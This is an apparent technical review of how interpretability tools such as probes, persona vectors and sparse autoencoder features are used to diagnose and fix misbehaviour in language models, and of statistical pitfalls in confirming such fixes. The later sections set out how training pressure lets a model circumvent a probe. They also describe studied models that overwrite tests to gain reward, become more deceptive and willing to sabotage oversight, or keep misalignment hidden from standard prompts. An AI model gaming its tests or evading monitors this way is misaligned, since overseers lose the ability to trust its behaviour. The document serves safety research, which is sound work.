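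*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the warning to language models. The title refers to a study that found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish, because the analysis tested many voxels without correcting for the number of tests. The paper's own demonstration uses BERT, a small language model, with random weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and looked for correlations between sentiment and the main directions of variation at each layer. Many of the correlations passed the usual 5% significance threshold, and a probe also predicted sentiment better than chance.

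Correcting for the number of comparisons would remove correlations like these, but it would not help when a probe reliably detects information about the words that even an untrained network passes along. That result could hold on new sentences without showing anything about what a trained model has learned. The paper therefore recommends running the same analysis on a randomised network and comparing the results.

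### Using one test set many times

Labelled data are expensive, so developers often reuse the same test set after each attempt. Later attempts then depend on earlier test results, so the set no longer counts as fresh data. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, demonstrated this problem with 10,000 random variables and labels unrelated to any of them. They kept variables whose correlations with the label agreed between the training set and a holdout set of 10,000 examples, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. Its accuracy on the holdout set was over 63%, though no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%.

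Their remedy, Thresholdout, is a program that controls the developer's access to the holdout set. The developer submits a quantity to check, such as a classifier's accuracy, and the program compares the quantity's average on the training data with its average on the holdout data. If the two are close, it returns the training average, so the developer learns only that they agree. If they are far apart, it returns the holdout average with some random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. Until the budget runs out, every answer is very likely to be within a chosen tolerance of the true average for the population. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as few of them draw on the budget. The proof assumes that the holdout examples are independent draws from that population.

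Thresholdout guarantees accuracy only for the quantity the developer submits. If that quantity is the share of responses that a probe flags, the reported flag rate will be accurate but will still include the probe's lasting error. A quantity that compares the responses with correct human labels would measure the behaviour itself.

Amodei left open how many scans would be too many, but there is now a way to calculate this for sampling noise. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) restricts the test's reply to one bit, which indicates whether a new model beats the best so far. The final model can depend on the test set only through these replies, and few sequences of them are possible. With 5,000 test examples, 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, the measured accuracy is within 2.4 points of the truth for the first model and within 4.7 points for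 the seventh, with 95% confidence that all the margins hold together. For the 1,000 responses in the earlier examples, the same formula gives 5.3 and 10.5 points. These margins again apply to what the test measures, which for a probe is its flag rate.

Limiting feedback to one bit need not slow development much. AI agents that received one-bit replies found models at least as good as those found by agents that received full scores. The agents could still overfit. In separate runs where they had access to the validation data and were told to maximise the score at all costs, validation results were over 10% better than holdout results at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

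Interpretability tools often return many readings, such as one for each layer or feature, which makes reusing the tools riskier. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, study benchmarks that score several criteria and let users weight them however they like. With a fixed number of criteria, the test set needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. Once the number of criteria reaches roughly that logarithm, the test set must grow with the square root of the number of submissions. They also attacked four language model benchmarks with thousands of submissions. When feedback covered separate tasks, the attacker came first on the reused data but not on held-out data in 95% of trials, compared with 49% when feedback gave only a new best overall score. These attacks were deliberate, and it is still an open question how often ordinary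 development runs into the problem.

### How much benchmarks were overfitted

The best-known tests of ordinary test-set reuse found surprisingly little overfitting. Researchers had compared classifiers on two image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for almost a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for both, following the original procedures as closely as possible. Accuracy fell by 3–15% on the new CIFAR-10 test set and 11–14% on the new ImageNet test set.

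That drop could have come from years of tuning to the old images, from a difference between the old and new images, or from chance. The new test sets were too large for chance to explain it. If tuning were responsible, later models should have lost the most, because their developers had had longer to adapt to the old images. Instead, each point of improvement on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test, and the models' ranking barely changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

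*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) gives one reason why model comparisons hold up when a test set is reused. If two models mostly succeed and fail on the same images, an unusually easy test set raises both their scores and does little to change which one scores higher.

Deliberate tuning on a test set can also do only modest damage. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on five image and language tasks, trying 30 random training configurations at a time. Choosing the configuration by its test score inflated reported accuracy by an average of 0.1 to 2.8 points, depending on the model type and task. In 35 of 40 cases this was less than the ordinary variation between runs, and the best model type was the same on every task. But random search does not use earlier scores to decide what to try next, so a developer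 who studies each result before designing the next fix could overfit more.

Hu and Tang found much larger effects with small test sets. In their experiments, language models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions for classification and mathematics tasks and kept a rewrite if it scored better. The final score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 test items and by 1 to 5 points with 256. After the first round, most rewrites made performance worse, so there were few real improvements to find. When a newer model started from an instruction that already worked well, scores on 16 test items rose by 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, while held-out accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0 points. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused items removed the average bias, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

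A developer comparing 20 similar fixes on a few dozen labelled responses is in a situation more like Hu and Tang's than the ImageNet researchers'.

A developer can also estimate the inflation without new data. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly draws smaller samples from a benchmark's tasks, ranks the models again on each sample, and measures how far the winner's score on that sample exceeds its score on the full set. It then rescales the average excess for sample size and subtracts it from the top score. On a benchmark of 500 software tasks with 173 models, this lowers the leading score from 79.2% to 78.3%, a drop larger than 7 of the 13 improvements that set new records on that benchmark in 2025. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. The method assumes independent tasks and a fixed set of models, and the paper proves that the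 remaining bias becomes relatively small as the number of tasks grows. A developer could apply the method to 20 candidate fixes, but resampling the same detector's readings can correct only for sampling noise.

The benchmark results may be less reassuring for a probe's flag count, because the count isn't compared with labels that people have checked. An image test does compare a classifier's answers with such labels, so nearly all of the error in its score is sampling noise.

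### Errors that fresh data repeats

A closer comparison is research in which one predictive model chooses an action and another evaluates it. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examines work on assigning refugees to cities. Researchers predict each person's chance of finding a job in each city, choose the assignment with the highest predicted employment, and then use predictions to estimate how much employment would rise. Many of these studies fit one model to choose the assignment and another, on separate data, to evaluate it.

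This separation removes the noise caused by using the same data twice. But two models with the same simplifications can make the same mistakes about the same people, and the chosen assignment will then favour people and cities for which those mistakes make the predicted outcomes too good. Bastani and colleagues prove with small examples that the resulting false gain can be arbitrarily large, even when the models are accurate on past data. They also simulated a refugee programme in which no assignment could do better than chance, and the standard method estimated employment gains of around 60%. Of the 55 management papers they surveyed, 53 relied on this kind of evaluation.

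To get the equivalent of separate data, a developer could fit a second probe to new examples using the same recipe. The two probes might still share systematic errors, because they look for the same kind of direction in activations or learned from similar prompts.

Bastani and colleagues recommend using actual outcomes instead of predicted ones. If the original assignments were random with known probabilities, researchers can look at the people who went where the new policy would have sent them and weight their outcomes using those probabilities. The estimate is unbiased but can be very noisy. To check a fix in a similar way, researchers can read a random sample of the model's responses and count the bad ones. This requires reliable labels and enough responses to measure a rare behaviour. The refugee researchers have since produced estimates from actual outcomes for their own programme, so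 the criticism of their method does not show that the programme had no benefit.

### Layers, thresholds, features and steering strengths

Developers make many smaller choices with the same data before they compare two fixes, typically starting with which layer a probe will read. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) compared twelve layers and found that reporting the best one, instead of a layer chosen on other data, inflated accuracy by only 0.001 to 0.019. Neighbouring layers often carry similar information, so twelve layers can amount to far fewer than twelve independent candidates. The bias was larger in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which probed models trained on brain recordings. Choosing the layer on test data raised the best score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In 9 of 36 comparisons, an inner layer seemed to beat the model's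 final output only because the researchers had chosen that layer on test data.

The usual protection is to choose the layer without looking at the test data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compares all 32 layers by cross-validation on the training set, fitting the probe on part of the data and scoring it on the rest. Luck in the test data then cannot affect the choice, but the chosen layer may still work poorly on the cases that matter. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), selecting on validation data gave layers 4 and 5 of Llama 3.3 70B for two of the probes. These layers separated lies from honest answers weakly or hardly at all on most evaluations, so the researchers used role-play data to choose later layers for their main results. More validation data of the original kind might have led to the same early layers.

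Choosing a threshold on the test data also inflates accuracy. Suppose a detector gives random scores to 20 good and 20 bad responses. It will appear to classify about 59% of them correctly, on average, at whichever threshold works best. With 200 of each, the figure is 53%. AUROC avoids this bias, but a developer who reports recall at a threshold needs to choose that threshold before seeing the test data.

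Sparse autoencoders give a developer many more candidates to choose from. If 10,000 features are unrelated to a behaviour and to one another, and a developer scores each on 100 good and 100 bad responses, the best will have an AUROC of about 0.66 by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) addresses this with knockoffs, artificial copies that preserve the features' correlations with one another but are related to the labels only through the original features. The method selects a feature only if it predicts the labels sufficiently better than its copy. This limits the expected share of false discoveries among the selected features, provided the developer has modelled the features' joint distribution well. It does not guarantee that suppressing a selected feature will change the model's behaviour.

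Steering experiments involve a similar search. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tried 33 settings for each steering direction, combining eleven groups of layers with three strengths. The researchers kept the setting that most changed how often a marker appeared, as long as accuracy on a set of questions stayed within five points. If all 33 settings had a true rate of 50%, and the researchers tested each on a separate set of 200 prompts, the highest measured rate would be about 7 points too high. They used the same prompts for every setting, which would probably make the error smaller. For steering towards evaluation, they chose the setting on prompts that they hadn't used in training or the final evaluation.

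*Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), a study of steering to reduce sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), chooses the steering strength on half of the questions and tests it on the other half. It also compares each steering direction with ten random directions at the same strength, because pushing a model hard in almost any direction can change its answers.

These choices multiply if the developer makes them after seeing the fixes. Someone who reads 32 layers after each of 20 fixes and reports the most encouraging result has chosen from 640 readings, though many will be closely related. Outsiders can't correct for this unless they know how many results the developer chose from. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes this problem at Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes, where some companies could test several versions privately and publish only the best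 score. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the highest score by about 100 points. A developer who reports how well the winning fix did should therefore also report how many fixes, layers and settings they tried.

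## Fixes chosen with interpretability and how they were confirmed

Researchers who use interpretability to choose a fix usually confirm it by grading the retrained model's text. This avoids the interpretability tool's persistent errors, but the grading may use the same prompts, labels or judging model as the diagnosis. Some researchers also measure the original probe or feature again. The value of this second measurement depends largely on whether the fix acted on that probe's or feature's direction in activation space.

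### Flagging training data with persona vectors

Much of this work concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025, partly to find training examples that would change a model's character. A persona vector is a direction for a trait such as evil or sycophancy, calculated as the difference between the model's average activations when it shows the trait and when it does not. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a developer needs only a written description of the trait to extract its vector automatically.

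To score a training example, the developer compares the response in the dataset with the one the model would already give:

score = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

Here v is the persona vector, a(x, y) denotes the activations for prompt x with the dataset's response y, and y′ is the model's own response. A high score suggests that training on the example would shift the model towards the trait. Without the subtraction, the score would also be high for examples that resemble what the model already writes, and training on those would change the model little.

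*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) connects this score to influence functions, which use gradients to estimate how each training example affects a model. The paper defines influence as an example's effect on the activation along v, instead of on the probability of one particular answer. The formula reduces to roughly the persona-vector score if we ignore the curvature of the loss and how the weights link one input's activations to another's. Scoring 1,000 examples took 142 seconds with the simple version and 1,170 seconds with the full one.

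They tested both on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using four datasets. Half the examples in each dataset were benign, and the other half contained insecure code, bad medical advice, objectionable opinions or mathematical mistakes. They ranked the examples, removed the highest-scoring ones, retrained the model, and had a language model grade its answers for the trait from 0 to 100. Removing these examples substantially lowered the grade in every setting. The full calculation worked best, while the simpler scores often matched ordinary influence functions.

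This confirmation is behavioural because the grader scores text without using the persona vector. Kowal and colleagues kept Chen's grading set-up to make the results comparable, so any error in that grader would carry over, and the replication is not fully independent. They could also compare the rankings with the datasets' own labels, but these were cruder than the scores because they did not show that some bad examples did more damage than others.

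Measuring the persona vector again after retraining would have been weaker evidence. The filter removes examples that score high on the vector and leaves any that teach the trait in a form the vector doesn't detect. The remaining data therefore push the model less along the vector, even if they still teach the behaviour. A low reading would partly reflect the removal of high-scoring examples.

### Steering and ablation during training

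Chen and colleagues also use persona vectors to steer a model while it trains. The developer adds the vector for the unwanted trait to the activations, which makes the bad responses in the training data more likely before the weights have changed. Training then puts less pressure on the weights to strengthen the trait. When the developer stops adding the vector after training, the model should show less of the trait than it would have without the steering. Bhalla and colleagues call this explaining away a concept.

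Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Helena Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025, deletes the direction instead. The model must fit the training data without using the concept. If v has length one, deletion changes the activations h to

h′ = h − (v · h)v

A probe that reads along v then gives

v · h′ = v · h − (v · h)(v · v) = 0

As long as the deletion stays in place, the probe's reading at that layer is zero for every response, harmful or harmless, so its AUROC is 0.5. Models pass this check equally often whether or not the fix worked, so the likelihood ratio is one. The reading confirms only that the deletion is working.

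If the developer removes the deletion after training, the reading can vary again, but a low value may still be weak evidence about the behaviour. During training, the loss did not depend on the activation along v at that layer, so gradients flowed through every direction except v. If the data rewarded the unwanted behaviour and the model could produce it without using v, training could have taught it to do so while barely changing the reading along v.

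Suppose harmful and harmless responses differ by two standard deviations along v and by one along a second direction, with independent normal noise in each. A probe on v has an AUROC of 0.92. Deleting v lowers that to 0.50, but a retrained probe could reach 0.76 by using the second direction. The activations therefore still carry information about the behaviour that the original probe cannot detect.

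Steering a finished model away from the trait creates a similar problem, because subtracting the vector lowers every reading at that layer by the same amount, whether or not the model's behaviour changes.

Bhalla and colleagues found that steering during training can also make the steering vector less effective. They were trying to strengthen a model's refusals of harmful requests. After training, they added the refusal vector at a range of strengths and measured how often the model refused. The vector had less effect on models trained with steering than on others. A vector recomputed from the trained model was also less effective, but by a smaller amount, so the original vector being out of date explains only part of the loss. Their first method steered the preferred responses towards refusal. When they instead steered the rejected responses, so that the steering would account for what the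 model would otherwise learn from the data, the vector remained more usable.

These measurements are of the vector's effect on behaviour, so a probe on the same direction might have stayed accurate. But they show that a direction found before training may not have the same role afterwards, even if the reward never included its score.

A fix of this kind can also leave the behaviour in place under certain conditions. Inoculation prompting is a text-based relative of steering, in which the training prompt asks for the unwanted trait so that training puts less pressure on the model to adopt it generally. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a dataset that leads GPT-4.1 to identify as Hitler when a prompt contains a particular formatting instruction. Models trained without inoculation did so 31% of the time. Most models trained with it almost never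 did, but restoring the inoculation prompt raised the rate to nearly 100%. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", brought the persona back at substantial rates. Bhalla and colleagues argue that prompting and steering work by the same principle. If so, a steered model might seem free of the trait on ordinary prompts and still show it when something in the prompt produces similar activations.

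### OpenAI's persona features and the repair

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used sparse autoencoder features to investigate what causes emergent misalignment. They trained copies of GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code or of bad advice in one of eight subjects. A GPT-4o grader then judged the models' answers to 44 prompts for malicious intent and encouragement of illegal or unethical acts.

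The researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to analyze activations in GPT-4o's middle layer. They compared each feature's average activation before and after the harmful training, kept 1,000 candidates with large increases, and steered the model with each one to test its effect. Ten features controlled misalignment most strongly. The leading one, which they call the toxic persona feature, is most active on speech by morally questionable characters and on prompts that tell the model to play an unrestricted character. Increasing it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and decreasing it suppressed misalignment in the retrained models.

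The diagnosis and the steering tests used the same 44 prompts and the same grader, so the measured effects of the chosen features may partly reflect how they were selected. When the researchers ranked features on the harmful training data instead, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100, so it is unlikely that they were chosen only because of the 44 prompts. This second search did not repeat the steering tests, so it supports the choice of candidates more than the size of their effects.

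The repair was further training on correct examples. Training the insecure-code model on secure code for 35 steps, with four examples per step, reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous response. Training it on correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%. The feature helped to explain the fault, but Wang and colleagues do not describe using it to choose either dataset, and secure code is an obvious remedy for a model damaged by insecure code. Because the feature apparently did not guide the repair, measuring it afterwards is a more independent check than measuring a direction that the fix had deleted.

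That reading largely matched the behavioural results. The toxic persona feature became less active as misalignment fell, but after training on health advice it remained above its original level. In other tests, the model repaired with health advice also wrote more insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Even with secure code, some measures on a broader set of misbehaviours had not returned to their starting level after 180 steps. The feature therefore gave a useful warning about the health advice repair, though testing for insecure code would have given a similar one.

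Dubiński and colleagues later found that a comparable repair could leave misalignment that standard prompts don't reveal. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. Almost all of its answers to the usual questions were aligned. When the researchers told it in a system prompt to fill in a template as a Python string, as in a coding task, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The effect was small and came from two of the eight questions.

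The difference was much larger when the two kinds of data were mixed than when the model was trained on one after the other. With 20% insecure code, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned under the coding prompt. Without that prompt, the rate stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of the data was insecure code.

These results may explain an early signal in the OpenAI study. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect examples, the toxic persona feature became more active with only 5% incorrect examples, though none of the answers to the 44 prompts were misaligned. Misaligned answers appeared only at 25% incorrect health advice or 75% insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues found some misalignment under the coding prompt with as little as 5% insecure code, so the feature's early rise may have reflected misalignment that the 44 prompts missed. A developer who trusted those prompts would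 have treated the rise as a false alarm. This connection is a guess, because Dubiński and colleagues used chat data in place of correct code and did not measure the feature. Giving coding prompts to the models in which the feature rose early would test it.

A stronger example comes from GPT-4o models that Wang and colleagues trained to cheat on programming tests. These models also scored 0% on the main misalignment test, although the toxic persona feature was more active than in models trained on honest solutions. The feature's activity showed a difference that the main test missed, and other behavioural tests found that the models were more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight.

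The toxic persona feature missed other bad behaviour. Brief training on human-written answers made GPT-4o somewhat incoherent, and it gave some misaligned responses, but the feature was not very active. A low reading is therefore weaker evidence than a high one. Readings also tend to be too low when they were used to choose the fix, or when the fix deleted the direction they measure. A reading that stays high after such a fix is harder to dismiss.

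### How well features track behaviour

A feature can influence behaviour without being a good measure of it. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated OpenAI's comparison on four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. For each model, they read descriptions of the features that had changed most and selected about 30. Steering with one feature in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful training. They also steered three of the models with 50 random features from the same pool, which produced at most 0.2% misaligned answers on average, while the selected features produced 2.2% to 4.6%.

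However, the rise in a feature's activation during training did not predict how strongly the feature affected behaviour. After a fix, a developer could see one feature's activation fall sharply while features that matter more remained active. The features that caused the most misalignment were also not always good at removing it. The top ones in Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B failed to restore alignment in all three subjects tested.

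Vetter and colleagues then used the features to search for training data that might teach misalignment. They scored a million web documents and retrieved stories about villains and domination. Training on these documents did not reliably make the models misaligned, but training on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. A feature can therefore find text about the right subject that does not teach the behaviour, and only retraining shows whether the text teaches it.

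Finding the direction first is one way to reduce overlap between diagnosis and confirmation. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts a set of persona directions before creating any misaligned model, then tests them by intervening in models and comparing the results with random controls. The directions therefore can't have come from quirks of the misaligned models used in the later tests.

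### Choosing preference data before training

In June 2026, Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* announced a product based on the data search that Bhalla and colleagues describe. They ran Dolci, an open collection of about 260,000 preference pairs, through a version of Llama 3.1 8B and recorded the sparse autoencoder features in both responses of each pair. They grouped features that often appeared together and grouped the pairs by subject, without using the preference labels. Then they looked for subjects in which the preferred responses contained a group of features more often than in the rest of the dataset. To guard against chance, they kept only effects that had the same sign in two separate halves of the data.

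After training, the researchers compared the predicted changes in features with the changes in the model's responses. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation between groups of features (R² = 0.9). For patterns tied to particular kinds of prompt, R² was 0.58.

Goodfire presents the 0.9 as the accuracy of predicting what the model "actually learns". But it used the same autoencoder to make the prediction and to measure the outcome, on prompts from the dataset used in training. Suppose that a feature labelled "refusal" actually responds to apologies. If the preferred responses contain more apologies, the method will predict a rise in the feature, and the feature will rise when the trained model apologises more. The prediction will be correct, although the model may refuse no more often than before. The result is good evidence that the data change these features predictably, but the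 claim about behaviour needs separate tests.

Bhalla and colleagues ran such tests. The autoencoder's features suggested that Dolci would teach models to comply with harmful requests. After training, the models did refuse fewer of these requests on public safety benchmarks, which supplied their own prompts and did not use the autoencoder. Across four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the most dependable fix was to subtract a detector's score from the reward, which makes the score a training target.

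Their formatting experiments have an even cleaner confirmation. They tried to stop Llama 3.1 8B from learning to overuse one element at a time, such as bold text, tables or emoji, and counted each element with a text search. Many fixes reduced the other elements too. Some probes intended for one element responded to decorative formatting in general, so a low reading from the bold-text probe would not have shown which element had changed. Autoencoder features were more specific but reduced formatting less overall.

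The search also found four unwanted habits that few developers would think to test for: inventing web links on sensitive subjects, responding to nonsensical physics questions with flattery, showing enthusiasm for an odd genre of fan fiction, and recognising which benchmark a question came from. The best intervention for each habit reduced it on average, but only the reduction in links was statistically significant. Choosing the best intervention may also have made the reductions look larger than they were. For the physics and fan-fiction tests, the researchers based new prompts on the groups that the features had identified, so the tests would not show whether the habits persisted outside those groups.

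The fan-fiction result shows why cleaning one dataset may not be enough. Bhalla and colleagues used text-pattern searches to remove fan-fiction examples from the preference data, but training still strengthened the behavior somewhat. They then found a larger group of similar examples in data from an earlier training stage.

To test the method on known faults, the researchers planted unusual habits in 5% of the training prompts. One made the model bring up goblins in about half of its responses, and all four kinds of fix reduced this. The experiment mainly tests removal, because the researchers already knew the habits and built the directions for them from separate synthetic examples. Goodfire says its search also identified the goblins, but that is easier than finding an unknown fault, especially a diffuse one like overconfidence, which was also planted.

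*From Data to Behavior* (2026) relies less on feature labels for its predictions. It summarises a dataset as a pattern of activations, adds that pattern to the original model's activations while the model answers test questions, and measures how often unwanted behaviour appears. The outcome is behavioural, but adding the pattern may not have the same effect as training on the data.

In Goodfire's experiment on OLMo 2 7B, removing 30,000 preference pairs ranked by a probe cut harmful responses by 63%. Goodfire repeated the filtering with pairs ranked at random, by a gradient-based method and by GPT-5-mini, which was also the final grader. Any grader bias would most likely have favoured GPT-5-mini's own selection, but the probe's selection worked better when the most pairs were removed. When the fewest were removed, the gradient-based method and GPT-5-mini both did better than the probe.

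However, the diagnosis and the evaluation used the same 120 prompts. Before ranking the data, the researchers tried steering with the probe direction at layers 16 to 26 on these prompts and chose layer 20, then later reported the reduction on them. The overlap probably had little effect, since they chose the layer by how steering changed the original model, not by the result of retraining. They also ranked the 20 language models that had written the dataset and removed the responses of the four worst, which cut harmful responses by 84%. Four ranking methods each picked a different set of four models, so this result was again the best of several attempts.

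A classifier can create the same overlap if it both selects the data and defines the test. *DETER* (2026), a study of how to keep medical knowledge out of a model during its initial training, acknowledges that the classifier behind some of its test sets may miss the same medical text as the selection of training data. That text could then stay in the training data and also be missing from the medical test set. The study therefore also tests its models on outside collections of text and on benchmarks, which cover some of those gaps.

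## How training pressure changes what a detector reads

A developer who filters a dataset uses the detector's scores once, before training starts. If the score is instead part of the reward or the loss, it affects training throughout the run, and the model may change in any way that lowers it. Some training methods apply the pressure to lower the score only to the text the model writes. Others apply it to the activations too, so the same text can get a lower score than before.

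### What each route can change

The most direct route is the penalised loss, L_LM(θ) + λ · s(h_θ(t)), which adds λ times the probe's score to the ordinary loss for predicting text. Here θ is the model's weights and h_θ(t) is the activations it computes while processing a text t. If t comes from a fixed dataset, training can't change it, so the score can fall only if the activations change. The model's own writing will probably change too, because later layers compute it from those activations, but the penalty doesn't depend on what the model writes.

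When the model writes the training text itself, its average score can fall in two ways. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, a study from Goodfire, separate them by splitting the gradient of the average score. In simplified form,

∇E[s] = E[s · ∇log p_θ(t)] + E[∇s(h_θ(t))]

where p_θ(t) is the probability that the model writes t. The first term makes high-scoring texts less likely. The second lowers the score of a text that stays the same. A developer who treats the score as a plain number, without differentiating through the probe, keeps the first term and drops the second.

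That is what happens when a probe supplies a reward from the trained model's own activations. Suppose a change to the weights moves the activations but leaves the probability of every text the same. The first term is zero in that direction, so even if the move would lower the probe's score, the reward pushes the model there only when the second term is included. However, the same weights produce both the text and the activations, so an update that changes the text usually moves the activations too. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports that activations shifted away from what the probe detects under a reward penalty alone.

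A frozen copy removes this possibility from the reward. The score becomes s(h_θ₀(t)), where θ₀ is the original weights, so any given text always gets the same score. The drawback is that the reward depends only on the text, as it would with any grader that reads answers, and not on how the trained model arrived at it. If the model has since learned a new fact, or a new reason for saying something, the score still depends on how the original model processes the answer. The copy also doubles the number of weights to store. Prasad and colleagues concluded that they could have avoided this extra storage, because their probe ranked answers about as well on the trained model.

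A developer can also use the probe in preference training. The developer samples two responses to a prompt, scores both with the probe and marks the lower-scoring one as better. Direct preference optimisation, the basis of one of Wehner and Fritz's two methods, then makes the better response more likely relative to the other. The score determines the label but does not appear in the loss, so no gradient passes through the probe. The labels stay fixed during training if the developer ranks every pair beforehand. But if the developer keeps sampling new pairs and ranking them with the current model, the method becomes much like using a reward computed from the model's own activations.

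| Route | What the score pushes on | What training cannot change |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient through the probe, on existing text | Activations | The text |
| Reward from the trained model's activations | Text, with activations moving as a side effect | The probe, unless the developer retrains it |
| Reward from a frozen copy | Text | The score of a given text |
| Preference pairs ranked in advance | Text | The label on each pair |

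Training pressure on the text can fix the behaviour, but it can also teach the model to express the same behaviour in words that the probe scores lower. How a developer combines token scores affects how easily this happens. For example, a long answer with one bad passage may have a low average score but a high maximum.

Wong and colleagues separate the effects of text and activations by running the trained model's answers through the original model. Suppose the probe's score averages 0.9 on the original model's answers. On the trained model's answers, it averages 0.6 when the original model processes them and 0.2 when the trained model does. The new wording then accounts for 0.3 of the fall and the changed activations for 0.4. For a behaviour defined by the text, such as giving harmful instructions, the 0.4 can't reflect an improvement, because both models processed the same words. The 0.3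 might reflect an improvement or an evasion, and somebody has to read the answers to find out which.

### A model with two numbers

Suppose a model's internal state consists of two numbers, x and y. The probe reads x, but the strength of the unwanted behaviour depends on x + y. The model starts at (2, 0), and training moves it to (0, 2). The probe now reads 0, but the behaviour is as strong as before. A real fix would have moved the model to (0, 0), where the probe also reads 0. The training penalty, λx, is zero in both cases, so which one training favours depends on the rest of the loss.

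The ordinary loss rises by k for each unit by which x + y falls below 2, so k measures how much the task rewards the behaviour. Each unit of y adds c to the loss, perhaps because other computations need those activations.

| Final state | Probe reads | Behaviour | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), unchanged | 2 | 2 | 2λ |
| (0, 2), moved | 0 | 2 | 2c |
| (0, 0), removed | 0 | 0 | 2k |

With λ = 1, k = 0.5 and c = 0.2, moving the behaviour gives a loss of 0.4, compared with 1 for removing it. If the task rewards the behaviour less, with k = 0.1, removing it gives a loss of only 0.2, the lowest of any option. Raising λ to 10 would not change either result. A stronger penalty increases the loss from leaving the model as it was, but it does not affect whether moving the behaviour gives a lower loss than removing it.

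Gradient descent reaches these states gradually. In the first case, with a step size of 0.1, the first step lowers x to 1.9. The behaviour is now slightly weaker than the level the task rewards, so the second step raises y to 0.03 while x falls to 1.85. By step 39, x has reached 0 and y is 1.14. A developer who stopped there would find a probe reading of zero and a behaviour 43% weaker, which looks like a partial success. If training continued, y would keep rising and the behaviour would be back to full strength by about step 68. In the second case, y never rises because the penalty for raising it exceeds the task reward, and the model ends at (0, 0).

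None of this requires a model to intend to hide anything, so Fel and colleagues prefer the word "circumvention" to "obfuscation." In a real network, the activations have thousands of dimensions, and nobody knows k or c beforehand. Both may also change as the model learns.

### How much the task pays for the behaviour

In reinforcement learning, it is sometimes possible to estimate k roughly. In one of Wong and colleagues' tasks, a small language model, Qwen3-4B, has to solve programming problems but can also get the reward by overwriting the tests. Honest attempts succeed about 35% of the time at the point when this cheating usually takes over. They calculate that, with a monitor that is right 90% of the time and penalises whatever it flags, cheating has an expected reward of 0.8 and an honest attempt about 1.25.

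That calculation assumes that the monitor's errors are random, as they were when Wong and colleagues simulated a monitor by flipping correct labels. Random errors give the model no pattern to learn. A real probe's errors usually follow a pattern, and a model that finds it can again score higher by cheating. In a simplified version of the task, a solution that passes the tests earns 3 points, a flagged one earns nothing, and cheating always passes the tests. If we ignore false alarms, an honest attempt earns 3 × 0.35 = 1.05 points on average and cheating earns 3 × (1 − recall), so cheating is the better choice when recall is below 65%.

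If the problems were easier and honest attempts succeeded 70% of the time, recall would have to fall below 30% before cheating became the better strategy. Making the wanted behaviour easier lowers k without changing the detector, which may help to explain why adding easier problems reduced cheating in Wong and colleagues' experiments.

Fel and colleagues derive a similar result for a two-layer linear network. They delete the direction that carries an unwanted feature and let the network continue training. The feature immediately begins to return along another direction, at a rate of about

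rate = β × ‖w‖

where β is the weight that the best linear predictor for the task would give the feature, and ‖w‖ is the length of the output weights that remain after the deletion. A feature that doesn't help with the task has a β of zero and does not return. A useful one returns faster the more useful it is, and it does so along a direction that the output layer already reads.

A developer could keep finding the new direction and deleting it. Fel and colleagues simulated this in a small nonlinear network. When they waited 20 or more steps between updates to the deletion, the feature had time to return in a form that a new linear probe could read, with an R² of at least 0.90. When they updated it at least every 10 steps, a linear probe recovered almost none of the feature, but a nonlinear probe still recovered nearly all of it, with an R² of 0.99. The network was also still using the feature,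 since its accuracy was 0.80 and it could have reached at most 0.65 without it.

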